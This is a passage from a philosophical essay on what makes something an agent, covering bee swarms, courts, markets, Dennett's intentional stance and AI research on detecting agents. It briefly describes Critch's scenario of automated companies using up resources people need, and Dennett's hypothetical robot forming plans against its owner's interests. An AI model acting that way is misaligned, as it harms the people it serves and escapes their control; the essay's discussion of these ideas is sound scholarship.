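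Ismael compares three ways to organise a system. In a self-organising system, information from each sensor goes straight to some part of the machinery. On a ship, for example, a lookout who sees rocks on the left might pull a rope that turns the rudder to the right, without telling anyone. In a navigating system, the information goes onto one map, and the system sets its heading from that map. What she calls Dennett's model also has a map, and something uses it to work out a course, but the result goes only to an outside audience. On the ship, an officer would announce each heading over the radio while the crew kept steering with their ropes.

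We could tell these ships apart by drawing a false reef on the map. The navigating ship would turn to avoid it, while the ship on Dennett's model would announce a turn but sail straight on. The self-organising ship has no map on which to draw a reef.

People often behave like the navigating ship. A woman is walking to the station when a friend phones to say that the trains aren't running. She turns round and walks to the bus stop, even though the street looks the same as it did a minute ago. Ismael says the main advantage of a map is that a system with one can adjust to a change in its situation even when nothing it currently senses has changed. A record of the past also allows a person to make promises and carry out long plans.

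Ismael also argues that equipment that uses a lot of resources and does nothing doesn't usually evolve. This argument is weaker, since an inner story could be useful just for impressing other people. But people soon stop believing someone whose account of what she will do doesn't influence what she does, so even a story used to impress others must partly guide her behavior. Ismael admits that Dennett doesn't always treat the story as idle, and that he sometimes calls the machinery behind it the "control center", so she is arguing against only part of his view. She also grants that a lot happens in a person without the map, such as the beating of her heart.

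The map and the calculations done on it are an inner controller, because they gather the ship's information and direct the rest of the ship. They are not an agent, and they don't need an agent to read them. Each step requires only something that follows a rule, so a computer can replace the officers, and the regress stops at the first stage.

Ismael describes the ship and its map as coupled, like two pendulums on the same wall that affect each other's swing. But neither pendulum controls the other, so coupling alone can't make the map a controller. The map is a controller because it records both a position and a destination, which lets the heading depend on how far apart they are. The ship is like a thermostat in this respect, but a thermostat's only record of itself or its surroundings is the current temperature.

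### Hornsby on the whole person

Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, argues that only the whole person acts, not her neurons or inner maps. A part of her brain couldn't move her hand directly, because the hand is too far away. To move it indirectly, as people raise a blind by pulling a cord, the part would have to know how the hand responds to something nearer, and parts of brains don't know such things. The person can just move her hand, without knowing anything about nerves. Hornsby thinks that Descartes had the same problem. He held that the soul moves the body through a gland in the middle of the brain, but a soul that wants to raise a hand doesn't know what the gland must do.

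Hornsby expects her opponents to reply that they never credited bits of brain with such powers. Her argument shows that a bit of brain can't move a hand the way a person does, but not that it can't control one. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature through a heater without containing any information about how the heater works. So someone can accept Ismael's centre of control and still agree with Hornsby that only the whole person acts.

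Hornsby accepts that brain science can explain how people are *able* to raise their arms. But she thinks that to explain why a woman raised her arm, we have to mention the woman's reasons, and only a person has those. She criticises Dennett for treating people, their subsystems and thermostats as rational agents in the same sense whenever doing so helps to predict them. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it doesn't believe anything. If she is right, the regress never starts, because nothing inside an agent is itself an agent in the same sense.

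### How a swarm chooses a nest

A bee is a better candidate for an agent than part of a brain is, so a bee colony raises a different question than a brain does. In late spring or early summer, a queen and about half of her workers leave a crowded hive and settle on a branch nearby. The swarm can have up to 10,000 bees, and a few hundred of them scout for a hollow tree. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, running forward while shaking her abdomen and then circling back. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. She repeats this circuit more times for a better site, and 100 or more times for an excellent one.

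In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that the dances on a swarm advertise many sites at first but eventually only one, and the swarm then flies there. But nobody had seen a bee count the dancers, and swarms occasionally took off while two groups were still dancing for different sites, so the dancers' apparent agreement might not be what triggers the flight. In a 2006 article in American Scientist, Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino investigated whether the bees wait for a consensus among the dancers or for a quorum, a sufficient number of scouts at one site.

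They worked on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that the bees had to choose among the nest boxes provided. In one experiment, they put each swarm in the middle of the island with two identical, excellent boxes 250 metres away in different directions. The swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both boxes, so they didn't need a consensus. The swarms started to prepare for flight once about 15 bees were at one box at the same time. Scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, so 15 bees at a box meant that about 150 were visiting it.

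In another experiment, Seeley and his co-authors tried to delay the quorum without disturbing anything else. They put five good boxes close together, which spread out the visiting scouts, and compared this with a trial in which the same swarm found only one box. All four swarms took longer to leave with five boxes, averaging 442 minutes against 196 with one. With only four swarms, there was a one in sixteen chance that all would go the predicted way even if the number of boxes made no difference. But the average time more than doubled, and the consensus theory gives no reason to expect a delay.

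The swarms also chose well. When offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, nearly all of them took the large one, although scouts never found it first. As more bees visited the large box, fewer visited the others.

Part of the explanation is a stop signal. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout committed to one site may give this signal to a scout dancing for another, and a bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that among foraging bees, one signal causes only a brief pause and seldom ends a dance, but the effects of several signals add up.

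A simple model shows why this matters when two sites are equally good. Let *x* and *y* be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and let *u* be the share that is uncommitted. For two equal sites, the equation in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* comes down to

d*x*/d*t* = *γu* − *αx* + *ρux* − *βxy*.

The terms stand for scouts that discover the site themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts that dancers recruit, and scouts that stop signals discourage. The equation for *y* is the same with *x* and *y* swapped, and subtracting it gives

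d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = (*ρu* − *α*)(*x* − *y*).

So a lead grows if *ρu* is larger than *α*, that is, if each site's supporters recruit faster than they lose interest. When the scouts have settled into an even split, *ρu* − *α* equals *βx* − *γu*/*x*. Without stop signals, *β* is zero, so the difference is negative, any lead shrinks, and the swarm stays divided. With enough stop signals and persuasive enough dancers, the difference is positive, and a small chance lead grows until one site wins. Stop signals favour neither site, but they break the tie by returning more bees to the pool that dancers can recruit from.

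### Whether the swarm decides

Most bees in a swarm never visit a potential nest site, and most scouts visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective* points out. Foraging works in a similar way. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* reports that bees compare neither the food sources nor the dances for them. Better sites win recruits faster. Each scout may decide how long to dance, but if deciding means picking the best of several options because it is the best, no bee decides where the swarm will live, so if anything decides, it is the swarm.

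A race picks out the fastest runner without deciding anything, so a decision takes more than picking out the best. A swarm also acts on the result. When the scouts at a box reach a quorum, they return to the swarm and press themselves against other bees while making a high-pitched sound. The other bees shiver to warm their flight muscles to at least 33°C, and then the whole swarm flies to the box. The choice can also go well or badly for the colony, which needs space to raise its brood and store its food. The workers seldom breed, so they have little to gain from a site that is bad for the colony. The swarm therefore comes close to meeting Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for a minimal agent.

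A swarm can choose a site even though each bee only follows its own rules, just as *E. coli* can swim toward food even though it is only molecules reacting. Insects can also make this kind of choice without dancing. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes house-hunting ants that slowly lead each other to a new site and wait longer before recruiting for a poor one. Once enough ants are recruiting for one site, they start carrying their nestmates there, which is quicker.

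Ismael would class a swarm as self-organising, and she says such systems don't pool their information. This is too strong for honeybees. The number of scouts at a box combines the findings of many bees, and it triggers the move. The swarm can choose between sites, but it has no representation of itself and can't reconsider how it chooses. No bee, and nothing the bees produce, records that the swarm is on a branch, that it needs a home before winter or that it could wait for better weather.

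### Three judges and a contract

A group of people can write down its conclusions, notice that two of them conflict, and change its procedure. Its conclusions can conflict even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes her client damages. Under the law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
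|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court votes on every question, it will rule that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that she isn't liable. Legal scholars first described this problem in courts. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that any group that gives reasons can face it, and he called it the discursive dilemma.

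In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that a better voting rule won't solve this problem. Suppose that a rule gives the judges equal weight and treats all statements alike, so that whether the court accepts a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that she broke it, and two accept that she isn't liable, so the rule must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none and the court still has to answer every question, the court must say that there was no contract, that she didn't break it, and that she is liable, which is also a contradiction. List and Pettit's theorem extends this result to groups of any size.

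A court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the contract and the breach, and deducing the verdict from those votes. It will then hold the builder liable, although two of its three judges think she isn't.

List and Pettit use this to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their view, an agent acts on beliefs and aims that fit together reasonably well. A group that votes on each question separately will sooner or later contradict itself. To act as one agent, it must be ready to accept conclusions that most of its members reject, so we can't find out what it thinks about a question just by asking them about that question. List and Pettit hold that the members' attitudes and the group's procedures together settle what the group thinks, and that there is no group mind separate from the members. But a lawyer who wants to predict a court's next ruling may do better to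 study what follows from its earlier rulings than to poll the judges.

Ismael reaches a similar conclusion. She says a court hasn't decided anything until somebody announces a ruling on its behalf, and that the ruling belongs to the court, not to any one judge. She thinks a person's inner story speaks for the whole person in the same way. On this view, we shouldn't expect to find a self somewhere in the brain, just as we shouldn't expect to find one judge who makes the court's decisions.

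An individualist can accept the theorem and still deny that the group is an additional agent. The judges know the procedure and intend to treat whatever it produces as the court's ruling, so their votes and intentions explain the verdict. Similarly, three friends who choose a restaurant by adding up their scores may end up at one that is nobody's favourite, but we don't need a fourth agent to explain the choice. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has developed a view of this kind, in which statements about what a group did are really about what its members did, including what they authorised a spokesperson to do.

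The individualist is right that the dilemma doesn't establish group agency on its own. It shows that a group's conclusions can differ from those of its members, but a formula can produce such conclusions too. List and Pettit's case depends more on how groups then act on their conclusions and keep them consistent. The individualist can still point to a difference between groups and brains. Neurons have no reasons for what they do, so there are no reasons at that level to compete with a person's own in explaining her actions. Judges do have their own reasons, and in a court of three these may explain everything the court does.

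Members' own choices explain less in a large company. A company may keep to a plan after everyone who drew it up has left. Its accounts, contracts and budgets record what it owns, what it has promised and what it is aiming for, and its managers compare results with the budget and give instructions. These records serve much the same purpose as Ismael's map. People do all the reading and writing, but what they do at work depends on the company's recorded position, and often not on what they would have chosen themselves. This is a good reason to count the company as an agent, even if a complete account of its members would in principle leave nothing out.

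### Whether a market resists

Markets can also seem to be agents, especially when a government tries to suppress them. When it caps a price, queues form, quality drops and people pay bribes. When it bans a trade, smugglers take over. When a currency collapses, people start to pay in foreign money or cigarettes. The response varies with the obstacle, as it would if an agent were looking for a way round it.

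An example with bread shows how this can happen without anything looking. Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds, bakers bake 20*p* loaves a day and customers want 120 − 20*p*. At £3 both numbers are 60. The government then caps the price at £2, so bakers bake 40 loaves, customers want 80, and people begin to queue. Customers would still buy all 40 loaves at £4 each. If they all value their time equally, the queue will therefore grow until the time each of them spends waiting is worth about £2. Counting that time, a loaf now costs them about £4, more than before the cap. Nobody was aiming at £4, although it might look as if the market had punished the government. The bakers bake less because the extra loaves are no longer profitable, and the customers queue because they would rather wait than go without.

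Prices carry information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a rising price leads people to use less of something scarce even if they don't know why it is scarce. A price is in this way like the chemical that brings slime mould together, and Ismael lists market economies among self-organising systems. But a price doesn't represent the market, and nobody uses it to work out what the market should do next. Individual shopkeepers control their stock by feedback, cutting prices when bread goes unsold, but the market as a whole has no target. If flour becomes more expensive, the price of a £3 loaf settles at a new level, and no mechanism corrects the difference.

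In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch discusses processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. One of his examples is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

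Critch is mainly worried about AI. In his story, companies let software manage them because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The story ends the same way whether the software replaces managers or engineers first. Critch concludes that making each company or AI system safe may not be enough if the pressure to compete remains.

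He calls this pressure a control loop, but it is one only in a loose sense, because faster companies push out slower ones without anything measuring how far production is from a goal. He chooses not to call such processes agents because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helps. He does offer an informal definition for readers who want one, on which a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across those of the agents that carry it out and it tends to keep going when somebody interferes with one of them.

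A market would be an agent by this definition, but so would a traffic jam. A jam can last for hours while every car in it leaves and others take their place, and removing one car makes little difference. But a jam isn't trying to do anything, so being hard to stop is poor evidence of agency. Critch is right, though, that it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop the process.

### Colony, corporation and market

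| | Bee colony | Corporation | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it outlast its members? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do its members settle on one option and carry it out together? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can things go well or badly for it as a whole? | Yes | Arguably | Hardly |
| Does it use a representation of itself to decide what to do? | No | Yes | No |

Insect colonies, corporations and markets can all run without a boss who knows everything, and all can outlast their members, so neither fact shows which of them are agents. A colony is a simple agent with no model of itself. A corporation has a model of itself, but its aims may come entirely from its founders, owners and staff. Nicholson thinks that a machine serves only ends that others gave it, and on that view a corporation with no aims of its own could be more like a machine than a colony is. A market doesn't act as a unit or represent itself,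 so the only agents in it are the people and organisations that trade.

Those organisations can include a group that really does resist a price cap. Suppose that the bakers meet in secret, agree to sell bread only at £4, and send inspectors to each other's shops. Customers would again pay £4 a loaf, but now a group would have chosen the price and would be working to keep it. The government could break up this cartel by arresting its organisers, whereas a bread queue has no organisers, and another would form the next morning even if everyone in it were arrested.

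## Telling an agent from a device by its behaviour

A market under a price cap can behave as if it wanted the old price back, although markets don't want anything. So behaviour can mislead, but when nobody can say who or what controls a system, people often have little other evidence. Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them.

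### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. Dennett described three strategies she could use, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, someone playing chess against a computer would predict its next move by measuring the voltages in its chips and applying the laws of physics. In principle her prediction would always be right, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, she would read the program and work through its instructions by hand, assuming that the machine works as designed. This is quicker, but a faulty chip would make her prediction wrong. From the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense. If she has left her queen unprotected, she expects the computer to take it. This takes seconds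 and requires no knowledge of the chips or the program, but she will be wrong whenever the computer plays badly.

Dennett called a thing an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail from the intentional stance, and he held that being a believer is nothing more than this. On the standard theory, an agent is something whose beliefs and desires lead it to act, so his test for believers is also a test for agents.

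The test doesn't depend on whether the system has a controller. Someone who played against the Turk could predict its moves by assuming that it wanted to win, whether he thought the box held a man, a magnet or an evil spirit. He didn't need to know whether some part of it directed the rest.

### Whether the pattern is only in the observer's eye

This seems to make agency depend on who is watching. A being that could predict both the computer and the woman by physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance. If an agent is just something that observers find it useful to treat as an agent, then neither the computer nor the woman would be an agent for that being.

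Some of Dennett's early remarks sound instrumentalist. Instrumentalism usually means treating a theory as a useful tool and not as a description of the world. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his view that we decide whether a computer is an intentional system on pragmatic grounds, without asking whether it *really* has beliefs. For a while he also called his own position instrumentalism. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to consider this label "a tactical error", since he had always been a realist of a sort.

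Dennett answered the point about the clever being by imagining a Martian who can predict the path of every particle on Earth. A human visitor overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to bring home some wine, and predicts that a car will soon stop outside and a man will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing by tracking the particles. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the human's success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. The husband might take a different road or go to a different shop and still arrive with wine. The Martian would have to calculate each route separately and wouldn't see what the routes had in common.

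Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defines the kind of pattern the Martian misses. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending a description of the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

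He then applies this to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays the same at the next tick. With exactly three it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could be built from such groups, which could then play chess against itself. Someone who knew only the rule for cells could predict the game perfectly, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. If they recognised the game, they could just work out White's best move. No cell controls the others or contains a plan, but treating the whole pattern as a chess player makes predicting it far less work.

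The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in her brain. Daniel Dennett disagrees, because many small details can add up to an orderly result without any orderly process behind it. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in a bird represents those principles.

Dennett's reply shows that agency can depend on more than the observer's convenience, but not that there is always one right answer about whether a thing is an agent. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that either is wrong. In the same way, one person might do well by treating a system as an agent and another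 by treating it as a mere mechanism.

Other philosophers have proposed stricter rules. With a long enough code book, someone could translate the flickering of a candle into a game of chess, but all the chess would come from the code book. Millhouse (2021) therefore suggests that a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's behaviour into that pattern. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and desires isn't needed if a single mechanical explanation covers the same behaviour, as it does for a thermostat.

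### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate which of the two kinds of explanation to choose. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by its goal. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish wouldn't explain why the stone falls in a curve. A neural network that plays Go is easier to predict from the goal of winning, even if it only reacts to the current position, because its rule is a huge list of numbers.

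Their method works like this:

1. The observer lists the devices and the agents that the system might be, and gives each a weight.
2. She works out how probable each of them makes the behaviour she has seen.
3. She takes the weighted average for the devices, *D*, and for the agents, *A*.
4. If she began by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is now *A*/(*A* + *D*).

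In an invented example, a toy on wheels stands in the red corner of a room whose other corners are blue, green and yellow. Someone shoves it into the middle three times, and each time it rolls back to the red corner. The agent hypothesis is that the toy wants to be in the red corner and gets there nine times in ten. The device hypothesis is that it rolls off at random after a shove and is equally likely to end up in any corner. The probability of three returns to red is 0.9³, or 0.729, under the agent hypothesis (*A*) and 0.25³, or about 0.016, under the device hypothesis (*D*). If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the toy is an agent is now 0.729/(0.729 + 0.016), or about 0.98.

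Suppose the observer also considers a device that follows the rule "after a shove, return to the red corner" and succeeds nine times in ten. This rule predicts the toy's behaviour exactly as well as the goal does. If she started with a probability of 1/2 for the agent and 1/4 for each device, the probability of an agent after three shoves is only about 0.66. If she had instead given the return rule 1 per cent and random rolling 49 per cent, it would be about 0.96. Further shoves would soon rule out random rolling, but each would change the probabilities of the goal and the return rule by the same factor, so the choice between those two depends entirely on the priors.

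Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions more weight, so that one *n* bits long would start with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This helps with the stone and the Go network, but length barely separates "return to the red corner" from "be in the red corner". They say the thermostat is on a "knife edge" for the same reason, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are equally simple. In a sufficiently powerful programming language, the observer can also describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount of code that works out what the agent would do. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider counting a description's running time as well as its length.

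They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead of it, which already allows more than 100 trillion rules. The possible agents headed for a balloon by the best route, with some rate of mistakes. Converted into odds, the results were:

| What the triangle did | Result |
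|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, more than 250 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device, more than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned toward another | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, about 12 to 1 |

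These results mostly agree with common sense. The triangle that dawdled still counted as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard enough to reach to make up for the triangle's mistakes. The device hypothesis predicted the random walk better than the agent hypothesis did, but guessing each move with a four-sided die would have worked slightly better than either, so this result is less informative than it looks.

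The verdict on the triangle that switched goals depends heavily on the observer's list of possible agents. Orseau and colleagues had included agents that occasionally switch goals. When they allowed only agents that stick to one goal, the same path favoured a device by about a trillion to one. They accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

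The triangle also had no goals of its own. The experimenter chooses its series of moves in the simulator, much as a boy might pull the strings on Frankfurt's spider. So the method can detect that behaviour has a purpose, but not whose purpose it is. If applied to the Turk, it could detect that the play was aimed at winning, but not that the aim was Schlumberger's.

### Changing what the actions do

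Watching the toy in the red corner can't show whether it has a goal or follows a rule, but interfering with it might. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy (how they choose actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If it sets off to the left, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time, so it sets off to the right. If someone makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time, setting off to the right succeeds only 30 per cent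 of the time, and a mouse that has learned this will set off to the left. If someone changed the ice for a single run without warning, even a clever mouse would still set off to the right, so the test is about what the mouse does after many runs.

Someone could test the toy by swapping the wires to its wheels, so that the signal that used to turn it left now turns it right. The toy passes if it ends up in the wrong corner a few times and then learns to steer the other way. If it keeps going to the wrong corner, it was only following a rule.

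This approach also avoids mistaking lucky accidents for agency. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. Judged only by what it actually does, it might seem to have the goal of stopping the water.

A thermostat fails too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room is too cold and leaves it on as the room gets colder still. The thermostat's designer, however, would have wired the switch the other way round if he had known that his customers had coolers. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, although the thermostat alone isn't. They say the same about software that learns by trial and error and is then frozen, because the training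 process adapts to changes in what actions do but the frozen program doesn't.

They infer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is a useful point, but it is odd to treat the designer and the thermostat as one agent. The designer would pass the test even if he had never built a thermostat, so it isn't clear what the thermostat contributes. It seems simpler to say that he is an agent and the thermostat carries out his plan. He could also have died years ago, since the test depends on what he would have built, not on whether he can still do anything about the cold room.

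Simple organisms may also fail the test. An *E. coli* with a mutation that made it swim for longer when food was getting scarcer would keep swimming away from food, and it would probably never learn to do the opposite. Natural selection would weed out its descendants, so a population of bacteria might adapt even though a single bacterium can't. But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde count a single *E. coli* as a minimal agent. If they are right, the causal test is best understood as a test for the ability to learn what one's actions do, which is more than minimal agency requires.

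Interfering with a system is still a better way to find out whose purpose a movement serves than only observing it. If someone reversed the controls of the triangle on the grid, the experimenter would soon adapt and the triangle would reach its balloon again. This would show that something in the arrangement was an agent, and unplugging the keyboard would then show that the agent wasn't the triangle.

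### Whether agency is relative to a frame

The thermostat fails the causal test on its own but passes it when its designer is included, so the result depends on where the tester draws the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They start from a version of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency and argue that each one requires such a choice.

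An agent's boundary is the clearest example of a feature that depends on the observer. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling her way with a stick, who may treat it as part of herself. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, but in more complicated cases the answer depends on which causes the observer includes in her model. Kenton and colleagues admit that the result of their own test also depends on this choice.

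An observer also has to choose which goals to count, because people can read a goal into anything. They could say that a broken thermostat that always calls for 20°C has the goal of calling for 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In mathematical terms, if a system values every outcome at zero, any action is as good as any other, so this "goal" fits any behaviour. To rule out such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

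The last condition is that an agent adapts to its circumstances. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, its moves change with the position, but the rule it follows never changes. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether such a program is adaptive depends on which changes the observer decides to count.

Abel and colleagues borrow the idea of a reference frame from physics. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the track. Her speed in either frame is a matter of fact, not opinion, and physicists can convert it from one frame to the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency, and they say they haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their main claim.

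Abel and colleagues show that people can choose different frames, but their claim that the choice is arbitrary is much stronger. Saying that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its weight and shape, which is a good reason to reject a frame that includes that goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing frames. If it is, the choice isn't arbitrary, and their position is close to Dennett's claim that some patterns are real.

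They also leave out Barandiaran and his co-authors' requirement that an agent maintain its own boundary. An observer can draw a line around half a bacterium, but the bacterium won't maintain that line. The observer's choice of boundary matters more for thermostats and software, which don't maintain one themselves. When two people disagree about whether a program without an owner is an agent, they may simply have drawn different boundaries, for example if only one of them includes the people who keep its servers running.

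### Borrowed purposes

Even if everyone agreed on a frame in which the thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20°C, the American philosopher John Searle would still say that it doesn't want anything. A shopping list is about milk only because someone uses its marks to mean milk, which philosophers call derived intentionality. The shopper's thought about milk seems to be about milk without anyone using it that way, and they call this original intentionality. Searle holds that people have original intentionality and that computers, like shopping lists, have only the derived kind.

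Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is about a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rule book and passes back the answers it prescribes, which are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese. He doesn't understand a word, and Searle argues that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, book and room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

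If Searle is right, a device can pass a behavioural test without being an agent in the full sense, because the purposes we find in its behaviour may belong to somebody else. Dennett agreed that a machine's purposes are borrowed, but argued that ours are too.

He begins with the coin tester in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the tester into a state called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. If a metal slug puts the tester into Q, that is a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were struck in American mints on the same metal blanks as quarters, and ordinary machines can't tell them apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the tester because it accepts these coins, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside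 the tester has changed.

Searle and Fodor would agree with all of this, since they think a coin tester has only derived intentionality. Dennett then imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401. To protect the capsule, she builds a giant robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots. She will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans, some of which may go against her interests. Another robot might even talk it out of protecting her. On Searle's view, the robot's goals would still be derived from hers.

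But Dennett says we are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection shaped our brains because brains of this kind helped genes spread, just as the sleeper shaped the robot to keep her alive. If the robot's purposes are derived because of where they came from, so are ours, and we can't call derived purposes unreal without saying the same about our own.

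This comparison has a gap. The sleeper has purposes she can give to the robot, but natural selection has no purposes or foresight, so we can't have borrowed ours from it. Dennett knows this and thinks it is an advantage, because if every purpose had to come from an earlier one, the series would never end. On his account, it ends in a process that favours some designs over others without representing anything.

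This is a plausible account of how purposes began, but a "derived" purpose can mean one that came from somewhere else or one that still depends on somebody else. The coin tester's purpose depends on its owners, because they can change what counts as a mistake just by moving the device. A woman's wish for a cup of tea comes from a brain that evolved, but what would satisfy it now depends on her, not on natural selection. By this standard, the robot is more like the woman than the coin tester, because the sleeper can't change its goals by changing her mind once it can form its own plans and abandon her. Dennett has a good case that a thing made by somebody can have purposes of its own, but his coin tester still seems to have none.

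Fred Dretske thought that an artificial system might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when its makers finished it. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops and a state's meaning becomes fixed. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a meaning of its own, evolution should be able to do the same for states an animal is born with.

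### A device whose maker is unknown

Researchers have worked out what the Antikythera mechanism was for, although nobody knows who made it. Divers brought up the corroded lump of bronze gears in 1901 from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. The device tracked the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. Its inscriptions helped researchers work this out, but much of the evidence was in the gears. One gear had 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months. The device had this purpose even during the centuries when nobody knew about it.

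Searle can accept this. On his view, the device's purpose came from people who once existed, even if nobody can name them. A thing that never had a maker or user could not get a purpose this way, but it might still have original intentionality. Searle thinks this depends on whether a thing has the same causal powers as a brain, not on who built it. So for him, too, an unknown maker is no reason to deny that something is an agent.

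Searle and Dennett would disagree if the evidence fitted more than one purpose. Suppose a coin tester turns up in an unmarked crate halfway between Miami and Panama, and it accepts quarters and quarter-balboas equally well. For Searle, there may be a fact about which coins its makers had in mind, even if nobody ever finds out. Dennett would say that we could learn from a letter from the factory what the makers wanted, but not what the tester will be for when someone installs it.

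## What a person is, and whether a hidden controller would undo it

A person is an agent that can answer for what it does. A shop assistant who rejects a good quarter can give a reason when the customer asks why, see that it was a bad one, and apologise. If a coin tester makes the same mistake, its owner adjusts it or throws it out. Most agents can't answer for what they do. A female spider that eats her mate is acting, but there is no point in asking her to justify it. Philosophers disagree about which capacities an agent needs to answer for its actions.

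Newborn babies are not yet persons in this sense. It is still wrong to hurt them, because we can owe a creature care long before it can be held responsible for what it does.

### Locke, Frankfurt and Dennett on persons

John Locke gave the classic definition in 1694, in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He wrote that a person is a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He used this definition to decide who is responsible for which actions. Suppose the soul of a prince, carrying all the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler. The neighbours would see the same man as before, but Locke says he is now the same person as the prince and accountable only for what the prince did. Locke called "person" a forensic term, one used to assign praise and blame, and he applied it only to beings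 that can understand a law and be happy or miserable.

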